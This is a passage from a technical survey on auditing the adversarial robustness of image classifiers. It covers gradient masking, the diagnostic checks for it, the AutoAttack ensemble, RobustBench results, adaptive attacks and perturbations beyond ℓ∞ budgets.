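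The researchers who proposed random resizing considered an attack that averaged over many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to do this averaging. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the altered image in all ten trials, and accuracy still fell to zero. Another randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the network's units at random. Its developers tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step of a longer attack also reduced its accuracy to zero.

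The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. In the seventh case, accuracy fell to 5% for a method that detects adversarial examples and was not intended as a defence.

Two of the nine papers held up, and both used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues. The other, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, had already tested its network with a strong attack and reported a modest 16% accuracy at half the budget. The nine papers cover one type of claim at one conference, so their failure rate of seven in nine isn't an estimate for models in general. Most models in use have no special defence, and their gradients usually work well enough for PGD to bring accuracy close to zero.

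### Training that defeats only FGSM

Masking can appear even when nobody designed a defence to cause it. FGSM training lowers the loss on one altered copy of each image, the one the gradient step produces. That loss can fall because the network has become robust, or because the loss surface has bent so that the step lands somewhere harmless, as it did in the one-dimensional example in the PGD section.

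Kurakin and colleagues noticed label leaking, in which a model is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Such bending can cause it. "Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding" reports that a step in the one-step attack's direction can come to lower the loss instead of raising it. This explains why the effect also appears when the attack never uses the true label.

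Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked how a network changed during single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 iterations, FGSM and PGD with a budget of ε = 8/255 raised the average loss by similar amounts. After 60,000 iterations, PGD raised it far more, the loss surface had developed a sharp curve close to the training images, and the loss under FGSM no longer rose steadily with ε. A network trained on PGD examples showed none of these changes.

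When the collapse is sudden, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found FGSM training with a budget of 8/255 so unstable that the same recipe could produce a network that collapsed or one that didn't. One CIFAR-10 network had 33.5% accuracy under FGSM and 27.5% under PGD, while another had 73.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The collapsed network also had higher clean accuracy (78.0% compared with 67.0%), so an auditor who looked only at clean and FGSM accuracy would have chosen it over the more robust one.

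The same thing happens to large modern networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer, a type of image network, on ImageNet with FGSM. They started each FGSM step from a random point, a known remedy for masking, but training still collapsed after epoch 43 of 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). At epoch 57, the network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD, both with ε = 4/255. Just before the collapse, its accuracy under ten-step PGD had been within a percentage point of that of a network trained by another method, whose training did not collapse. Further training therefore destroyed real robustness while accuracy under FGSM stayed high.

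PGD can also overestimate robustness if the developer uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label a probability below 100%. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step adversarial examples with a large random start. Without smoothing, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 0%. When smoothing lowered the target for the correct label to 25%, accuracy rose to about 75%. Training on ten-step examples greatly reduced the effect.

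Smoothing doesn't always weaken the gradients used in training, although Naseer and colleagues offer a proof that it does. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the gradient for that label's score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 with ordinary labels and 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 with smoothed ones, which is larger in magnitude. The experiment doesn't depend on the proof, and it still shows that a high PGD score can come from a change in the training labels.

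### What the diagnostic checks imply

An auditor can often catch masking by comparing attacks whose relative strength is known in advance. These are the main comparisons in the evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result implies |
|---|---|---|
| PGD against FGSM | PGD leaves accuracy as low or lower | PGD is stuck or has poor settings |
| White-box against black-box | the white-box attack does better | the gradient is hiding adversarial examples |
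| Unlimited budget | accuracy falls to zero | the attack is faulty, since it could turn any image into one of another class |
| Random search against PGD | random search finds nothing new | PGD is missing examples that are easy to find |
| Many more steps | accuracy hardly changes | the original attack stopped too early |

Accuracy that is far lower under PGD than under FGSM passes the first check, but it can still reveal gradient masking. In the Swin Transformer, the gap exposed masking that worked only against FGSM.

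The second check would have shown that thermometer encoding was less robust than its white-box result suggested, using figures its inventors had already collected. Adversarial examples made on another network cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can always use the transferred examples, so the white-box figure must have been too high. Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image. If a black-box attack succeeds on images on which PGD failed, the auditor should look for what those images have in common.

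According to the guide, black-box attacks that don't use gradients do poorly on randomised models, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness. The auditor can hold the model's random choices constant and repeat the attack. If it still fails, randomness didn't cause the failure, and the attack itself probably has a fault.

The guide suggests running random search on only about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand random changes each, because it takes far more computation per image than PGD. The search starts with large changes and moves to smaller ones each time it finds an adversarial example.

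Too few steps can also make a training method look useful when it isn't. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with excessive weight decay and another with none. Against a five-step PGD attack, the first had 7.1% accuracy and the second 0.12%, but with 100 steps the first also fell below 0.1%.

The main network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is an example of a model that behaves normally. They trained it by penalising large input gradients, which makes gradient masking an obvious suspicion because attacks rely on those gradients. The network scored 54% under 100 steps of PGD, a white-box attack, and 63.6% on examples transferred from another network, so the white-box attack was stronger. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. The network scored 51.6% under AutoAttack, and doubling the steps of nearly all the attacks in that set raised the success rate by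 only 0.02%.

### Masked models that pass the checks

A failed check is firm evidence that an attack is missing adversarial examples. If random search finds one where PGD found none, PGD missed it. Passing is much weaker evidence that the attack is adequate, because all the attacks in the comparison may miss the same examples. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy them all.

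*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence of this kind. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of masking: the first four failures in the table above, plus a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget. They warned that the list might be incomplete, but Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that used it as a test for masking. One of these papers introduced parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during training how much to add.

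Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without this noise, using adversarial training in both cases. With ε = 4/255 and ten steps of PGD, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, the noisy network scored 44.5%, below the 50.9% without noise, so the noise had made it less robust. Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for the claim that the defence shows none of the five signs, and don't repeat the checks on their own networks. The fall from 60.6% to 44.5% doesn't depend on that claim. They recommend that auditors always include an attack with averaged gradients.

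Masking can also escape the checks in models without randomness. Naseer and colleagues say that some recent defences generally pass them, and Gomes's measurements of one, feature scattering, support this. At 8/255 it scored 71.5% under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from random nudges. SPSA's half-point lead over PGD is too small to count as a warning, because Gomes's percentages move in half-point steps, as they would with 200 images. With no limit on the perturbation size, PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. Yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%.

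A related defence, adversarial interpolation, did fail one check, because it kept 4.0% accuracy under unlimited PGD. Ma and colleagues had used it as an example of imbalanced gradients, which they say the usual checks can't detect. That claim is too strong, though an auditor could easily overlook the remaining 4%.

### Measuring masking directly

Gomes looked for a measure of how badly a network masks its gradients. One candidate is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of an image, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. If both perturbations change every pixel value by the full budget, a similarity of 0.72 means that they shift 86% of the values in the same direction.

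| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM–PGD similarity | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.72 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 76.0% | 39.0% |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.07 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 43.0% | 0.0% |

The measure separates the two suspicious defences from the PGD-trained network and takes less compute than AutoAttack. But the ordinary network, which has no defence, has the lowest similarity of all. A low value therefore shows that the first gradient poorly predicts where PGD ends up, which can be true of a plainly vulnerable model. Gomes also supports the measure by its correlation with the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy, but some of that correlation arises because both quantities compare the same two attacks. Typical values also vary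 with the network design, so an auditor needs a robust network of the same design for comparison.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) present software that checks the attack rather than scoring the model. It warns of six faults in the attack and suggests a repair for each.

| Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | use BPDA |
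| The loss changes by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance of the image | average the gradients |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | keep the best image found |
| The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | use more or larger steps |
| The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | attack the complete model |
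| An attack with no budget limit fails | change the loss function |

The worked example in the PGD section shows the third fault. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most used attack libraries. Many published robustness results may therefore be too high. The first four repairs are fairly mechanical, but the last two require understanding the defence. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

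An auditor can also test an attack on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model separately for each test image:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, and others altered by the full budget.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
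3. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

Every copy altered by the full budget is now an adversarial example, because the network puts it in a different class from the original. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support any claim about the real model. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, with about as many model runs as the attack uses, to make sure the planted examples aren't too easy to find.

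Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. The modified network keeps nearly all of the original's layers, so most of what blocks a gradient in the original also blocks it in the modified network. However, the new last layer changes the task, so an attack that finds the planted examples could still miss harder ones in the original model.

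## Attack ensembles and attacks designed for one model

An attack that works well on most models can fail completely on one, and an auditor can't tell in advance which model that will be. Auditors therefore usually run an attack ensemble, a set of different attacks, on each input and count the input as robust only if all of them fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the most widely used ensemble, AutoAttack. It was designed to run without tuning because badly chosen settings had made many published defences look stronger than they were. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

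### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. Long steps explore the whole budget and short ones improve on a good point, so Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and shortens it along the way. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

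- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss
- the best loss hasn't improved since the last check, and the step size wasn't halved then

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far. Each update also uses momentum. The attack moves 75% of the way to where an ordinary PGD step would land, then adds 25% of its previous move.

In the one-dimensional example from the PGD section, momentum helps Auto-PGD find an error that plain PGD misses. The label is wrong only for δ between about 0.21 and 0.79. With a fixed step of 2, plain PGD goes from 0 to 1 and then alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Auto-PGD goes from 0 to 1, then to −0.25, then to 0.375, where the label is wrong.

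Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks, using cross-entropy as the loss. Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 of the networks, but not by much. Accuracy averaged 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that was most often the best of the six. Auto-PGD's step-size rule mainly saves users from having to find that version by trial and error.

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. The first Auto-PGD attack uses cross-entropy. The second uses the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, where logits are the scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities:

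loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t is the score of the wrong class the attack targets, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The loss is negative while the correct class scores higher than the target and becomes positive once the target scores higher.

Suppose the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first class is correct and the second is the target. The DLR loss is −2/4.5 = −0.44. Multiplying every score by 40 gives −80/180, which is still −0.44 because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the gradient also stays the same. Under cross-entropy, the same multiplication would shrink the gradient to almost zero, as it did for the logistic regression in the previous section. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the DLR loss unchanged.

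Auto-PGD with an untargeted version of this loss reduced the average accuracy of the 43 networks to 48.5%, which is 5.5 points lower than with cross-entropy. Targeting a specific wrong class usually lowers accuracy further. AutoAttack runs the targeted version once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

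The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and it succeeds if that change is within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image. For the logistic regression in the FGSM section, the boundary is flat, so a single calculation gives the exact distance, 0.75/5 = 0.15. For a neural network, FAB has to repeat the approximation as the image moves. FAB also has a version without targets, but that version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

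The fourth is Square Attack, the random search that worked on decision trees in the FGSM section. On images, it tries up to 5,000 changes to square patches. It doesn't use gradients, so a zero or misleading gradient doesn't affect it.

### The worst result for each image

The table shows five invented images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attacks.

| Image | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
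|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | robust |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | not robust |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | not robust |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | not robust |
| 5 | right | right | right | wrong | not robust |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

No single attack reduces accuracy below 60%, but the model classifies only one image correctly under all four, so robust accuracy on these images is at most 20%. Square Attack is one of the two weakest attacks here, but it is the only one that fools the model on image 5. Leaving out FAB would not change the result.

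AutoAttack runs the attacks in the order shown and drops each image as soon as an attack succeeds on it. In this example, FAB would run only on images 1 and 5.

### Published defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from papers at leading conferences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but one model (the paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its results show only one). It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. The median difference in the main results table was 3.9 points. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the figure that the defence's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

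Six of the models show how differently the four attacks can perform. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
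| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 | 60.6 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Network by Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

The last network has no robustness, but an auditor who used only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have measured its robust accuracy at 89.5% and ranked it first among the CIFAR-10 models, most of which score below 65%. FAB failed on every image for the k-winners-take-all model, and Square Attack was the strongest single attack on that model and on MNIST. The DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

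Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has proved almost as robust as they first reported. AutoAttack leaves it with 44.04% accuracy, less than two points below the 45.8% left by their own 20-step attack in 2017. Researchers have since tried many attacks on this network, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that the accuracies left by the two strongest differed by only 0.03 points. The true figure is therefore unlikely to be far below 44%, although they warn that some attacks may have been tuned to this network.

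Croce and Hein also give nine results for randomised defences, all 5.9 to 37.7 points lower than the published ones. For three of them, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because it stops so close to the boundary that the next random draw often restores the correct label. The other six come from a defence in which randomness had little effect, so Croce and Hein ran all four attacks without averaging.

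### One attack compared with four on recent models

More recent networks show smaller gaps. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied whether robust classifiers categorise images as people do. Their paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, lists the accuracy of 17 ImageNet networks under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, measured on the same 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy is on average 3.0 points lower under AutoAttack. Four of the 17 networks are listed below.

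| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (Chen, 2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 78.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.1 |
| Swin-L (Xu, 2024) | 79.0% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 3.0 |

PGD and AutoAttack rank the 17 networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.994, so PGD alone would be nearly good enough for choosing between networks. It is less suitable for checking a fixed limit. If the maximum allowed drop is 25 points, the Wide ResNet passes under PGD, where it loses 21.2 points, but fails under AutoAttack, where it loses 27.2. The Wide ResNet and XCiT-S12 are also one of the few pairs whose order changes. The Wide ResNet does better under PGD but trails by 0.7 points, or seven images, under AutoAttack.

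These gaps shouldn't be taken as typical of an unfamiliar model. Reznik and colleagues chose the networks from the top of a list ranked by AutoAttack accuracy, so a network that resisted only PGD would never have been included. The feature-scattering network is one example, with a gap of nearly 28 points between its accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and under the full ensemble.

### RobustBench

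RobustBench, the public leaderboard introduced in the section on thresholds, sets one fixed perturbation budget for each ranking, such as 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet ranking uses a fixed sample of 5,000 photographs. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' results. If another attack gives a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard shows both results and ranks the model by the lower one.

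Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model because no standard attack tests them reliably:

- models whose input gradient is generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values
- models with random components
- models that solve an optimisation problem for every input before classifying it

An auditor with a model of one of these kinds can still run AutoAttack, but a high score would mean little.

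AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples even on the permitted models. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the most active units in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off and make the gradient useless. Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 additional points. A gradient-free attack shouldn't find so many adversarial examples that the white-box attacks missed, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks.

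In April 2026, the leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list was a network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, where the 2021 leader had scored 66.56%. The list had no entries dated after 2024, so it may not include the best current networks. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, the leader scored 75.22% on clean images and 42.67% under AutoAttack. For ImageNet, the best network in Reznik and colleagues' paper was a Swin-L, which scored 62.3% on their 1,000 images.

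*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the test is unrealistically strong because AutoAttack, at 8/255, alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it along with the classifier, so the objection holds only for attackers who don't know about it. An auditor whose system includes a detector should attack the detector and classifier together.

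### Accuracy at every budget from one run

The auditor has to rerun AutoAttack for every ε, whereas an ensemble of the minimum-norm attacks described in the section on thresholds gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε at once. For each image, the auditor keeps the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found.

Suppose one attack finds adversarial examples for five images at distances of 3, 9, 12, 5 and 20, in units of 1/255, and another finds them at 6, 7, 10, 9 and 15. Taking the smaller distance for each image gives 3, 7, 10, 5 and 15. Accuracy is therefore at most 80% at ε = 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. Either attack alone would have given a bound of 60% at 8/255.

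Scionis and colleagues built such ensembles from a pool of seven attack methods, with optional restarts and targets. They measured compute as the total number of forward and backward passes. Their algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra steps for an attack already chosen, gives the largest improvement per pass on 17 defended networks. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so an auditor can begin with the smallest and continue the same run if the result is close.

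They then tested the ensembles on 13 other networks at the usual budgets. Under ℓ2, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13, lowering accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet network. Under ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. Auditors therefore have little reason to switch for the most common audit, ℓ∞ at a standard budget. The new ensembles are more useful for ℓ2 and for anyone who needs the curve.

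Scionis and colleagues' comparison over whole curves is more favourable, with the largest ensemble matching or beating AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks under ℓ∞. However, they had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten budgets, which can distort the area under it. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, as they acknowledge, so it has no equivalent of Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. A network that hides its gradients could therefore defeat every attack in the ensemble.

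Scionis and colleagues suggest using the nested sizes to reject weak candidates early. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old network's curve after 12,000, more computation can't reverse the comparison, so stopping there saves two thirds of the work. They treat this result as proof that the new network is less robust, but the old network's curve is only an upper bound, and an untried attack could still bring it below the new network's.

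### What the attacks cost

| Attack on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM, including scoring | 3 |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | about 200 |
| AutoAttack, network with 0% accuracy under attack | 195 |
| AutoAttack, network with 67.8% accuracy under attack | 6,687 |
| Minimum-norm ensemble | 4,000 to 12,000 |

The AutoAttack figures are averages that Scionis and colleagues measured. Auditing a weak network takes few passes because the first attack fools it on every image and the other three never run. Each image that withstands all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 passes, so auditing a more robust model takes more computation.

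Croce and colleagues give running times on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a network that kept 62.8% accuracy. It took 1.6 hours on 5,000 photographs for a small ImageNet network that kept 25.3%. Based on the number of passes each attack makes, 100-step PGD on the first network would take roughly half an hour, and FGSM well under a minute.

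Many audits stop at one attack because of these running times. A developer who tests every version of a model can add FGSM or a short PGD run without noticing the delay, but a 12-hour AutoAttack run means waiting until the next day. Drawing a curve with ten AutoAttack runs on the same GPU could take most of a week. All these times are shorter on newer GPUs and longer for larger models.

An auditor can avoid much of this computation by running the fastest attacks first. If accuracy under FGSM is below the limit, the model has failed and the other attacks are unnecessary. A model needs the full ensemble only if it has not failed an earlier attack. Repeating AutoAttack with different random seeds is rarely worthwhile, since the standard deviation across four seeds was below 0.02 points on each of the four networks that Croce and colleagues checked.

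### Attacks designed for one model

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, which makes its scores comparable. Because the settings are fixed, a defence can block all four of its attacks and still fail against an attacker who has studied the defence. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Its designer works out which part of the model makes the standard attacks fail, then changes the gradient, the loss or the starting point to get around that part. Adaptive attacks often use BPDA and averaged gradients, both described in the previous section.

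Adapting the attack to the model changed the conclusion for several RobustBench entries. Each entry below adds a component to an existing robust network. The last column gives the lowest accuracy found after the attack was adapted to that component.

| Dataset and added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
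| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations from the signals inside a network, and Auto-PGD with BPDA bypasses this defense. For the neural ODE block, it was enough to run Auto-PGD on the original network and transfer the adversarial examples. AutoAttack alone showed all four networks to be 1.0 to 4.7 points more robust than the ones they were built from, but the adapted attacks showed them to be less robust. The first MeanSparse network would rank first on the CIFAR-10 list by its AutoAttack score, but it ranks second after the adapted attack.

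The corrections are only a few percentage points because the original networks were already robust. When a network has no source of robustness besides the defence, its accuracy under attack can fall to almost zero. For k-winners-take-all, RobustBench also records an adaptive attack that reduced another network with the same defence to 0.16% accuracy.

Designers often run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but surviving these attacks is limited evidence that a defence is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) examined recently published defences whose designers had tried to test them this way, and broke many of them with new adaptive attacks. Designers who believe in their defence may stop at the first attack that fails, when an outsider would keep looking for one that works.

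*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) shows how much work a designer now has to put into testing a defence. The defence replaces a network's last layer with one that compares each image with a typical example of every class. Some of those examples depend on what the old last layer predicts for the current batch of images, so a small change to one image can abruptly alter the comparison. Wang warns that an ordinary gradient attack would therefore make the defence look more robust than it is, and proposes running AutoAttack on several substitute models, including the network with its old last layer, and combining the results. This is a sensible precaution because, as the neural ODE block shows, adversarial examples from the original network may work on the modified one. But the test covers only the weaknesses that Wang thought of, so an independent attack would still be useful.

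RobustBench describes adaptive attacks as very useful but very time-consuming, and by definition impossible to standardise. Few audits have a budget for the days or weeks an expert may need to attack one defence, and the resulting code may be no use against the next.

AI agents could reduce the work of designing an attack for one model. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from 2025, gives a language-model agent the code of published defences and counts how many it can break. The first agents did far better on defences written as teaching exercises than on researchers' original code, which was harder to read and run. Those agents used models now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do today. An auditor who tries one doesn't have to trust its reasoning, because a short script can check that each altered image it produces is within the budget and that the unmodified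 model gets it wrong. If the agent produces no altered images, the auditor has learned only that this agent failed.

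## Perturbations left untested, and certified bounds

Even an attack that found every adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would not show how a model performs on a photograph shifted one pixel to the left. At a sharp black-and-white edge, that shift changes some pixel values from 0 to 1, far outside the budget, yet few people would notice it.

An auditor can test such changes, but each kind needs its own limit and its own search.

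| Change | What the limit applies to | How to search |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 perturbation | the sum of the changes to all the values | gradient steps on the values with the largest gradients |
| Rotation and shift | the angle and the number of pixels | try every combination |
| Visible patch | the area covered | gradient steps inside the patch, with no ε |
| Fog, snow, warping | the settings of the program that draws them | gradient steps on those settings |

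A 50 × 50-pixel sticker covers 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph, but an attacker can set its 7,500 colour values freely. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, describe earlier attacks that used patches on stop signs and altered eyeglass frames. A printed pattern has to work from many angles and in different light, so its designer usually averages the gradients over random views.

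Rotations and shifts are easier to search. Shifts of up to three pixels each way give 49 positions, and combining them with 31 angles gives 1,519 images. An auditor can run the model on all of them, so the result is exact for those combinations instead of an upper bound.

Kang and colleagues replaced random fog and snow with versions chosen by an optimiser. Random snow had little effect on their classifiers, but the optimised snow did far more harm, even though its flakes were fainter.

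### Training for one change and testing on another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against one kind of change and tested them on others. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, and the ℓ1 budget was 2000/255, or about 7.8, which is enough to move seven colour values from 0 to 1. They also allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. In the last two columns, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both kinds of attack.

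| Trained against | ℓ∞ alone | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | – | 61.1% | – |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | – | – | 65.7% |

An audit limited to ℓ∞ would favour the network in the first row, which fails on more than 80% of images when the attacker can also use ℓ1 changes. Training against both kinds helps a lot, but the resulting 61.1% is still below the 66.2% that a network trained only against ℓ1 reaches on ℓ1 attacks.

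Some of this conflict may be unavoidable. For example, an input might have one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, which average +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse the average of every weak feature but hardly moves the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but reversing the weak ones would require a budget of 400. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for problems of this form, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. They caution that real data are more complicated, and their jointly trained network does exceed 50% on photographs.

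An attacker can also mix the two kinds of change, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the ℓ∞ budget. This lowered the accuracy of the network in the last row from 65.7% to 56.0%, and of a similar MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. Testing each kind separately would have missed those failures.

Gradient masking can reappear when the norm changes. On MNIST, networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms allow an attack to push a single pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses it, so PGD finds nothing. Training against all three norms didn't remove the masking, and gradient-free attacks cut the resulting network's accuracy to 52%. An auditor who adds a norm should therefore repeat the checks for masking.

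Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on attacks left out of training. A score of 100 means a network does as well, averaged over six attack strengths, as networks trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for ℓ1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen attacks |
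|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

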